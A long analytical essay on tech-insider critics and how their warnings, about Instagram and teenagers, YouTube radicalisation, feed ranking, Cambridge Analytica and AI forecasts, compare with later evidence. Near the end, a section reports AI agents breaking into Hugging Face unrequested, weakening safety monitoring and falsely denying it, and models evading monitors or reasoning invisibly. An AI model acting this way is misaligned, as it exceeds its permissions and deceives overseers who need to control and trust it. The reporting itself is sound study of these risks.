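Maria Farrell, a writer who has spent much of her career on the non-profit side of technology, thinks the public welcomes some insiders far too warmly. *The Prodigal Techbro* (The Conversationalist, 2020) takes its title from the biblical story of a son who gambles away his inheritance and comes home to a feast, while his hard-working brother gets nothing. In Farrell's version, an executive suddenly finds his former employer toxic and gets newspaper columns, book deals and TED talks. She names Roger McNamee, Tristan Harris and James Williams, who, like Harris, used to work at Google and campaigns about attention.

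Farrell contrasts the converts, whom she calls prodigal tech bros, with hard-working activists who took no money from Google or Facebook. These include Nighat Dad, who defends women and dissidents online in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein, who has worked on technology and human rights for more than 20 years. Farrell believes the converts take attention and funding that such activists need. She also sees a moral hazard, because people have little reason to behave well from the start if they can get rich first and repent later. She calls the converts "reassurance, not revolution" because she thinks they mostly want to restore the industry's good intentions without changing who has power.

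*The Social Diatribe* (Aiken, 2020) applied Farrell's argument to *The Social Dilemma*. Aiken, a professor of forensic cyberpsychology, guessed that many of the people interviewed in the film had "cashed in their share options before developing a conscience", and complained that they lacked scientific training. She gave no evidence about their shares. But she had published a book covering much of the same ground years earlier, so her irritation illustrates Farrell's point about who gets heard.

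Nobody seems to have measured whether articles about Harris displace articles about Dad. The best reply to Farrell is that Dad and Harris know different things. Dad can describe what online abuse does to women in Pakistan, and Harris can describe how Gmail's designers talked about notifications. Farrell partly accepts this. She writes that movements bring together people who start far apart, and she had introduced a departing marketing executive to activists.

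Competition authorities face a similar moral hazard when they waive the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. They accept the unfairness because cartels are hard to detect without a confession, but they expect evidence in return. By that standard, Haugen deserved her welcome because she brought evidence, while Chamath Palihapitiya offered only remorse, which he softened within days.

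Farrell's criticism is strongest against founders, executives and investors who kept the money they had made. It is much weaker against Zhang, who investigated fake accounts while she still worked at Facebook, or Kokotajlo, who stood to lose money by speaking out. Some wealthy converts also want more than small adjustments. Chris Hughes, for example, called for the government to break up Facebook, which he had co-founded.

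### How memoirs describe complicity

Farrell complains that the converts tell their stories without admitting that people got hurt. A memoir has more room for such an admission. Media researchers examined 818 passages from the memoirs of Edward Snowden, who exposed US government surveillance, and of Christopher Wylie and Brittany Kaiser, who both worked for Cambridge Analytica.

All three admit that they helped with what they later condemned. But they also present themselves as outsiders who were too naive to understand everything that was happening and had too little power to change it. Kaiser calls herself "one of the enablers" but mostly blames the company's leaders. These writers need to have been close enough to know what happened without readers holding them responsible for it.

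This picture may be accurate, since all three held middle-ranking and often temporary jobs. But someone with more to answer for might write the same way, particularly if readers trust accomplices less. Reviewers mostly liked Wylie's book and disliked Kaiser's, which one reviewer called self-pitying. Readers could judge such a book better by checking when the author first had serious doubts, and what the author did and earned between then and leaving.

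### Whether the public still needs insiders

Joanne McNeil, a technology writer, argues that working in the industry no longer makes someone the best person to explain it. In Nieman Lab's *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic*, she recalls that people curious about a new Facebook feature in 2011 might have read a blog by someone who had worked on it, because newspapers covered the industry thinly. Now there are plenty of knowledgeable reporters who have "never taken Silicon Valley money". People were protesting Google's commuter buses in 2013, and McNeil asks why anyone should listen to former passengers who have only now come to agree with the protesters. She is also scornful of Haugen's move from whistleblowing to the Aspen Ideas Festival.

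McNeil is right when insiders are only offering explanation or opinion. A reporter who has covered Facebook for ten years may well understand it better than an engineer who spent two years on one team. But reporters can't read internal files unless someone provides them. Jeff Horwitz already knew a lot about Facebook when he met Haugen, and he still needed her documents. McNeil's argument therefore applies well to Harris's talks about AI, which he has never built, but poorly to people who disclose something new.

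### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel objects to what he calls criti-hype, criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype", as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises his argument. A company boasts that its product can do something extraordinary, and a critic believes it and warns that the product is therefore dangerous. The public then hears both the company and the critic say that the product works.

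*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of software meant to recognise emotions. US Senator Jeff Merkley worried that it could help governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. If the software can't read emotions, the more likely danger is that governments will accuse the wrong people, and a warning that describes it as highly accurate helps the manufacturer sell it.

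Insiders may be especially prone to overstating the power of what they built, because their own importance grows with it. For example, Wylie's story about psychological profiles made his work sound more powerful than his documents could prove.

Some products really do what their critics fear. Evidence of this is more credible when the company didn't produce it to impress customers. The memos about Facebook's 2018 ranking change are evidence of this kind, because researchers wrote them for colleagues and described a problem.

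### Are warnings about AI a form of advertising?

Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel by joking that a technology could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) makes the argument at length. It says that authorities in a typical moral panic stir up fear of a marginal group, whereas the people spreading fear of AI include the heads, chief scientists and investors of the companies building it. According to the paper, they also want huge investment and looser environmental rules so that they can beat China. It calls their alarm "sophisticated marketing hype", because a technology that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable.

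*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff to argue that stories of an AI takeover divert attention from the economic power a few companies already have. One of the stories it criticizes is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write after leaving OpenAI. Whittaker helped lead the protests at Google, so insiders are on both sides of this dispute.

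Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind, offers some first-hand support for the charge of distraction. He helped prepare for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and told TIME that technology companies had pushed it towards speculative and technical risks, which narrowed what governments agreed to. Google said the summit had led to important conversations about safety.

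The most careful reply is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper adds that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, including academics, did not share the executives' possible financial interest. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so he is not neutral either.

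Their reply answers the claim about causes better than it answers suspicion of individual executives. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both gain if investors believe their companies are building the most powerful technology in history. They may also sincerely fear it, but their warnings deserve less weight because they are still building it. The same suspicion makes little sense for Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. OpenAI would also have had little reason to threaten departing employees' equity if it regarded their criticism as free publicity.

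A sincere warning could raise a company's value by accident, but alarm can also cost the industry money. Luccioni and LaCroix list places from San Francisco to Thailand that have paused the construction of data centres, although local demand for water and electricity was also an issue. Reassurance can serve a company's interests just as well as alarm. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative while his company was selling it. If someone profits from a belief, that is a reason to check it more carefully, but it can't settle whether the danger is real. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is better evidence on that question than anyone's motives.

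Specific claims are easier to check, and Casey Newton complained in Platformer that the "right to warn" letter of 2024 had too few of them. He wrote, though, that he naturally sympathises with insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, because journalists often do the same and look foolish when the problem never arrives. He preferred a 165-page paper published the same day as the letter by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that April. It set out a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the dangers along the way, though Newton thought its hypotheses were still untestable.

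### What the critics did next

Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund, Situational Awareness, that bets on how AI will develop. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. He now has a financial reason to persuade people that AI will advance quickly. But he also loses money if he is wrong, which is more than most forecasters risk.

Few other critics have ended up with anything like that much money to manage.

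| What they did next | Examples |
|---|---|
| Founded a non-profit | Harris, Gebru, Kokotajlo, Hunter-Torricke |
| Wrote a book | McNamee, Haugen, Wylie, Wynn-Williams |
| Started an investment fund | Aschenbrenner |
| Joined or founded another AI company | Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Ran for office | Ross LaJeunesse, a former Google lobbyist who sought a US Senate nomination |
| Lost their livelihood or took a large pay cut | Zhang, Navaroli |

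Hunter-Torricke fits Farrell's description unusually well. He spent 15 years in communications, at companies including Google, Facebook and SpaceX. In February 2026 he launched a non-profit, the Center for Tomorrow, partly with money from a wealthy relative by marriage. He was also writing a book and thinking of running for the British Parliament. TIME noted that he had kept quiet about his concerns for years and spoke up just as the non-profit launched. He answered that people should want somebody who understands how technology leaders operate. His answer would be more persuasive if he could share more of what he knows, but he has signed a non-disclosure agreement and intends to keep it.

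Navaroli had also moved to another technology job and then to academia before Congress called her. She told The Markup that she now works for "a literal fraction" of her old pay, and that "just because you blow the whistle doesn't mean the bills stop". Stories like hers are probably more common than the table suggests, because former employees who can't find work are much less likely to be invited to speak about it.

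A new career doesn't prove that someone spoke out to get it. It is fairer to compare what they earn from it with what they would have earned by staying quiet. McNamee was already rich and had little to lose by writing a book. An AI researcher who gives up unvested shares for a salary at a non-profit is likely to earn much less.

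## How the warnings compare with later evidence

A company's memos can prove that it knew people were blaming its product for a harm, but showing that the product causes the harm usually takes an experiment or a careful comparison of many people.

### The Instagram body-image slides

The best-known line in Frances Haugen's documents comes from a November 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal (2021) added that the slide summarised research on girls who experience such issues, but later retellings often leave this out. For example, Haidt and Rausch (2026) write in *Social media is harming adolescents* that one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse.

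The survey covered Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries. Facebook asked each person six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a longer list, about bad experiences in the past 30 days, whether on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who said yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. The "one in three" therefore refers only to girls who had reported a problem with their body image. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a version of the slides with the company's notes, puts their number at fewer than 150 across all six countries. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points either way.

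In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), reported more of the results for teenage girls who had each problem.

| Problem | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
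| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Facebook used these figures to deny that Instagram was "toxic" for girls. But it also wrote in its notes on the slides that the survey recorded people's own perceptions and could not test whether Instagram caused anything. By that standard, the girls' answers can't prove that Instagram harmed their body image or that it relieved their loneliness.

According to another slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. Raychoudhury said this finding came from focus groups with 40 teenagers who were already struggling. Facebook also noted that a second survey had reached only accounts with up-to-date email addresses.

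The slides support the claim that Facebook knew many girls with poor body image thought Instagram made it worse, but that does not establish that the girls were right.

### Experiments on quitting

A better test is to pay some users, chosen at random, to stop using a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run with Meta before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. About a quarter could earn $150 by deactivating their accounts for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by deactivating for one week, so both groups knew they were in a study about quitting. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

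Quitting Facebook improved people's mood by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. Effects of this size would move someone from the middle of the population past about two people in every hundred. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

Women aged 18 to 24 who quit Instagram had a larger gain of 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is more likely than usual to be due to chance, but critics had been worried about young women all along.

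People who quit Instagram for the experiment spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram with those apps, and it would miss any harm common to all of them. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and nobody under 18 did.

Meta also ran its own experiment, Project Mercury, in 2020. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes it using documents from a lawsuit by US school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Haidt and Rausch report that one employee thought the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another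 compared burying it to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

The objection about media coverage is reasonable, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But Meta could have repeated the study with a better design. Allcott and colleagues reduced the effect of these expectations by having both groups quit, and they still found a small benefit. Meta did take part in their experiment the same year, and had agreed that it could not block publication.

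Project Mercury supports the claim that Meta had experimental evidence of harm from Facebook by 2020, but it is much weaker evidence of harm to teenagers on Instagram.

### Why reviewers disagree

Reviews of these experiments mostly find small benefits. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 trials covering 5,544 people, whose average age was 23. Cutting back on social media improved wellbeing by 0.17 standard deviations, which the paper called "only weak support" for restricting social media. Haidt and Rausch cite the same trials as evidence of consistent improvements, including 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

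They then estimate the effect of a 0.22 standard deviation improvement across a whole population. One wellbeing questionnaire has an average score of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.6% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations would reduce this to about 5%, cutting depression by a third. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that people close to clinical depression would gain as much as everyone else.

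A 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, reported a similar estimate for depression (0.22) from 35 studies, mostly of college-aged people. It concluded that the experiments support a causal effect, although results varied widely between studies.

Evidence about younger teenagers is thinner. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a review by 14 British academics for the UK government, found a small but consistent link between time on social media and poorer mental health. But poor mental health may lead teenagers to use social media more, or something else may cause both. The reviewers rated only one of seven earlier reviews as high quality, and found no experiment that reduced social media use among healthy adolescents.

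Such experiments have since begun. A UK government trial found that social media restrictions improved teenagers' health but had social drawbacks, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* describes a trial in England and Wales that assigned whole schools to use an app for cutting back on social media, with a final survey in February 2026. The organisers of a larger trial in Bradford plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*. They had not begun recruiting when they registered the trial in July, according to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026).

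Studies that follow teenagers over time also conflict. University of Manchester researchers followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found that time on social media did not cause later mental health problems, according to Briefly's *Social media time does not increase teenagers' mental health problems*. But *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* (Dolan, 2026) reported that a large review in March 2026 consistently linked social media with poorer outcomes. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) called the review's results weak and thought flawed methods had probably exaggerated them.

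Haidt and Rausch separate the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers today from whether it caused the rise in teenage mental illness after about 2012. *The Social Dilemma* encouraged viewers to link that rise to social media. Even a hostile review of the film for the Hoover Institution accepted its figure of a 189% rise in hospital admissions for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 14. A rise that coincides with the spread of smartphones could still have other causes.

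Haidt and Rausch's evidence comes partly from natural experiments, in which a technology reaches some places before others. When Facebook spread from college to college in the mid-2000s, students' mental health worsened soon after it arrived. This is better evidence than a national trend, but Facebook had no news feed for much of that period, so today's product might have different effects.

Official bodies disagree too. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three sets of American guidance from 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General's office wanted tighter limits on children's access, while the National Academies found that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health at the population level. Less than 1% of the cited sources overlapped.

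Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s could eventually test these warnings, but so far it has changed behaviour too little to do so. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that account ownership fell from 52% to 42%.

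Later evidence partly supports the claim that social media harms teenagers' mental health. Social media probably lowers mood slightly on average, at least in young adults, but it is still unclear how much it contributed to the historical rise in mental illness.

Direct harms such as unwanted sexual advances have stronger support, but their scale is easy to overstate. In Arturo Béjar's survey of Instagram users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 reported receiving such advances within a week. Haidt and Rausch apply that rate to 39 million American adolescents and get 5.7 million victims a week. Thirteen percent of 39 million is about 5.1 million, and the 39 million are social media users aged 10 to 19, a broader group than the one the 13% describes.

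### YouTube and extremism

Guillaume Chaslot warned that YouTube's recommendations promoted conspiracy videos. Many people went further and claimed that the recommendations led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" that turned them into extremists. Researchers have tested this broader claim using records of what people watched.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) followed more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small group who also tended to visit far-right websites. The researchers found no sign that recommendations were systematically leading other people to these videos, or that people moved towards more extreme videos the longer they watched.

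Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked 1,181 people in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). About 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for about 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers had usually subscribed or followed a link from another website, and had already scored high on racial and gender resentment. YouTube rarely recommended the videos to people who didn't subscribe.

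The claim that YouTube's recommendations commonly radicalise ordinary viewers is unsupported. But YouTube did show extremist videos to people who already wanted them, and an average over many viewers can hide a few who changed.

Later evidence supports Chaslot's original claim better. He, Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid collected eight million recommendations and found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos about 40% less often after it promised changes in 2019. This suggests that YouTube had been recommending more of them than it needed to, although counting recommendations can't show whether anybody believed the videos.

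### Engagement ranking and hostility

Facebook's researchers believed the 2018 ranking change rewarded anger, and the memos show that executives heard this. To test whether ranking makes people more hostile, researchers have to change what people see.

In autumn 2020, Guess and colleagues gave thousands of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed in chronological order for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they reported that these users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their dislike of the opposing party did not measurably change.

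This result weakens the claim that ranking was dividing America, but three months is short compared with years of using a ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues later objected that Facebook's emergency measures around the election had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. The experiment may therefore have compared a chronological feed with a ranked one that contained less misinformation than usual.

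Two 2025 studies of X (formerly Twitter) give the critics more support. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al.) compared about 800 users' ranked feeds with the chronological feeds they would otherwise have seen. Of the political posts, 62% in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them.

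In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 volunteers install a browser extension before the 2024 election. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by about as much. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

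Their method isolates hostile posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. That may explain why they found an effect and Guess and colleagues did not. However, nobody knows whether a two-point change lasts after the experiment ends.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) offers another possible explanation. Switching users from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed moved some of their political views to the right, but switching other users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after the switch. An experiment that only turns ranking off could therefore miss changes that ranking has already caused. But neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party.

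The evidence supports the claim that engagement ranking can put more anger in people's feeds. It only partly supports the claim that this ranking makes people more hostile, and none of these experiments can show how much of a country's polarisation the ranking caused.

### Cambridge Analytica's power over voters

Christopher Wylie's documents showed that Facebook data had reached Cambridge Analytica, and the UK Information Commissioner's investigation confirmed serious misuse of personal data. He also claimed, more dramatically, that the company had built a psychological weapon that could swing elections.

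In October 2020 Britain's information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament after her staff examined 700 terabytes of data seized from Cambridge Analytica. They found that the company mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. It had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought might be an exaggeration. Some of its staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. She also found that the company had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum, beyond early work on data from the UK Independence Party.

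Denham did not measure whether advertisements changed votes, but other research makes a large effect unlikely. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans voted for in general elections. Some advertisements matched to personality have sold more products, but selling someone cosmetics is probably easier than changing their vote.

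The claim that Cambridge Analytica could swing elections is unsupported.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and their colleagues made several predictions, and these have done very differently.

The race to build larger models did use much more energy, as insiders had warned. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and expected this to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main cause. A single question to a chatbot uses very little electricity, so the problem comes from the enormous number of questions and from training.

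Later evidence also supports their warning about bias. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested language models on the same content in standard American English and in African American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, sentenced them to death more often. Training with human feedback had taught the models to avoid openly racist statements, but it did not remove this hidden bias.

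The researchers also predicted that readers would trust fluent text that nobody had checked. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and many other courts have dealt with the same problem since.

Later evidence only partly supports the prediction that extremists would produce persuasive text in bulk. Propagandists use language models, but getting people to read the text is harder than producing it. When OpenAI banned an Iranian campaign in October 2026, it said the AI-written comments had drawn little attention.

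"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" described a language model as joining words together "without any reference to meaning." That description has held up worst as a guide to what the technology could do. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof that a computer checked. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whereas a sympathetic reader might supply missing meaning.

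Defenders can reply that current systems also learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, so they are no longer the kind of model the paper described, or that solving a problem doesn't require understanding. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who took the phrase as a limit on what language models could achieve was wrong. The paper's concern that building bigger models was misdirecting research now looks unsupported, at least if the aim was capable machines.

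### Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected companies to turn large language models into chatbots, spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and then combine the models with trial-and-error learning so they could act as agents. He thought the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations, close to Epoch AI's later estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

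He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game that requires players to negotiate, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that played at about that level. He seems to have overestimated AI-driven propaganda, which he expected to help split the internet into separate ideological zones. He correctly predicted that AI assistants would be widely used in 2026, but he did not foresee them solving famous mathematical problems.

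A fair assessment of the predictions also depends on how surprising they were. In the same month, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a test of competition mathematics by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. The general direction of Kokotajlo's predictions was therefore far from obvious.

Kokotajlo's forecast is well supported overall, but it isn't evidence that inside access helps, because he based it on published trends before he joined OpenAI in 2022.

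### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) also extrapolated trends. He estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about threefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together would increase "effective" computing power about tenfold a year. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or time to reason. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student, and he expected another jump of similar size by the end of 2027.

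Most of his claims have dates, so they can fail.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace many university graduates by 2025 or 2026 | They solve famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day | Supported |
| Key breakthroughs leak to China by mid-2026 | No confirmed public case, though companies might not know or say | Undecided |
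| AI investment passes $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Four US companies plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, not all of it for AI | Undecided, but on course |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | AI does much of the work under human supervision | Undecided, but closer |
| The US government runs its own project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028 | It has a task force and several bills, but no such project | Undecided |

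The spending total is the sum of the plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The best evidence on AI research comes from Anthropic, which estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Leading a quarter of the work is also far from replacing the researchers, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

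Aschenbrenner has done well on capability and money, where he could extend existing curves. He had no such curve for how governments would behave.

### Safeguards that lag behind capability

Jan Leike warned in 2024 that OpenAI was neglecting safety, and David Robinson made a similar complaint in 2026. Both implied that the capabilities of AI systems would grow faster than companies' ability to control them.

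The unrequested break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models strongly support this. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. It then described two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of these agents falsely denied doing so.

Monitoring is also getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. It also reported that recent models told to escape a weak simulated test environment evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did when the monitor had access only to their actions.

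According to Nolan, executives at both companies reply that more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. This may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the warning, because a model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if each failure does more damage. The executives accept this too. The list of 19 cases also doesn't show how often failures happen, because OpenAI's agents carry out a huge number of tasks.

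Nolan adds that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. On 28 August, just over a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The evidence supports the claim that safeguards would lag, and the companies' own disclosures show that they know it. The known damage has been far smaller than the disasters some insiders fear.

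### Why extinction forecasts cannot yet be scored

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That decade ends in 2036, and even then, humanity's survival would be weak evidence of whether he was right.

Suppose Hubinger puts the chance that humanity will not survive the decade at exactly 10%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The chance of survival is then 90% on Hubinger's forecast and 99% on the sceptic's. People could check the forecasts only if humanity survived. After ten safe years, someone who had thought the two equally plausible should still give Hubinger's a 48% chance of being the better one.

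Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions, so their probabilities can be checked against what happens. If it rains on about one in ten of the days when a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated. A probability given for an event in the next decade can't be checked this way, because the decade will happen only once.

Researchers can, however, check the steps in the argument. Insiders predicted that models would act against their developers' wishes outside the laboratory, and in 2026 some did. This makes the larger danger more plausible, but an AI system could break into a company and still be far from able to overpower humanity. Researchers could also ask Hubinger and the sceptic for predictions about the next year on questions where they disagree, such as how often new models will evade monitoring. Whoever predicted better would deserve somewhat more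 trust about the long run.

### The limits of a tally

These verdicts can't be used to calculate a success rate for insiders, because all the warnings became famous and people tend to forget the ones that fail. Few lists of AI warnings include OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, for example, though a fair count would have to. In February 2019 OpenAI, whose staff then included several of Anthropic's future founders, withheld the full version of the model because people might misuse it to generate deceptive text. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

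Vague warnings cannot be proved wrong. Almost any bad news in the next 20 years would fit Mrinank Sharma's letter about a world in peril. Aschenbrenner took a greater risk by giving dates and amounts, so his mistakes will be much easier to find.

A warning can also prompt changes that prevent later studies from confirming it. YouTube had already changed its recommendations, partly in response to critics such as Chaslot, when Chen and colleagues studied it. If their data had come from 2018, they might have found more people following recommendations to extremist channels. Earlier records from Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggest the difference would have been small, but many warnings have no such records to check them against.

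## What the warnings changed

Companies and governments changed many things after insiders spoke out, but some of those changes were already under way. A warning probably helped cause a change if the change came afterwards, the people who made the change cited the warning, and no earlier cause explains it equally well. A citation is weak evidence by itself, because politicians often quote a famous witness to support a law they already wanted.

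OpenAI's retreat from its exit agreements easily meets this standard, because the company acted within days of a news report and admitted that the terms were wrong. Most other cases are less clear.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's review

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed six named cases and concluded that each had some effect on the company involved. It counted increased public scrutiny as an effect, and almost any case reported in the newspapers will lead to that. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies but did not contact the companies. The table lists the main change AIWI credits to each whistleblower, alongside other possible causes of that change.

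| Insider | Change that AIWI credits | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google ended its Chinese search project | Leaks, a staff protest and political pressure |
| Timnit Gebru | Google set up a responsible AI unit | Google already had ethics researchers, but it reorganised them within three months of her departure |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft improved its image generator's safeguards | Nothing obvious, as Microsoft blocked prompts within days of the press coverage |
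| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles | US regulators had been investigating crashes since August 2021, well before the press published his files |
| Frances Haugen | The EU passed the Digital Services Act and the UK passed the Online Safety Act | Both were public drafts before she spoke |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "right to warn" letter | California passed SB 53 | An earlier bill already protected whistleblowers |

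Of the people in the table, Jones has the best claim to have caused a change, though it was the smallest one. AIWI is also inconsistent about Kokotajlo's influence. In its review, it says he and the letter significantly influenced SB 53, but in its announcement of the review, it says any direct link between his case and policy is unknown.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, in December 2020. Haugen revealed her identity in October 2021, so she can't have prompted the law, but she could still have changed its contents.

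Frances Haugen testified to the European Parliament on 8 November 2021, while the committee in charge of the law was still discussing the proposal, according to the Parliament's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testifies in Parliament on 8 November* (2021). The committee's chair, Anna Cavazzini, said in a statement on the Parliament's website that the testimony "will inform our ongoing work". Members asked Haugen whether the draft's rules on assessing and reducing risks were strong enough, according to the Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*.

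Those rules did change. The draft required the largest platforms to assess the risks of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and deliberate manipulation of their services. The final Act, which negotiators agreed in April 2022, adds serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. This addition is probably the best evidence that Haugen influenced the text, because it came after her disclosures and covers the same ground as Facebook's research on teenagers. Campaigners were also using her documents to call for a similar change. In *What Frances Haugen’s revelations mean*, Avaaz argued that the harms she had revealed went beyond illegal content, and that platforms should have to assess all the risks they pose.

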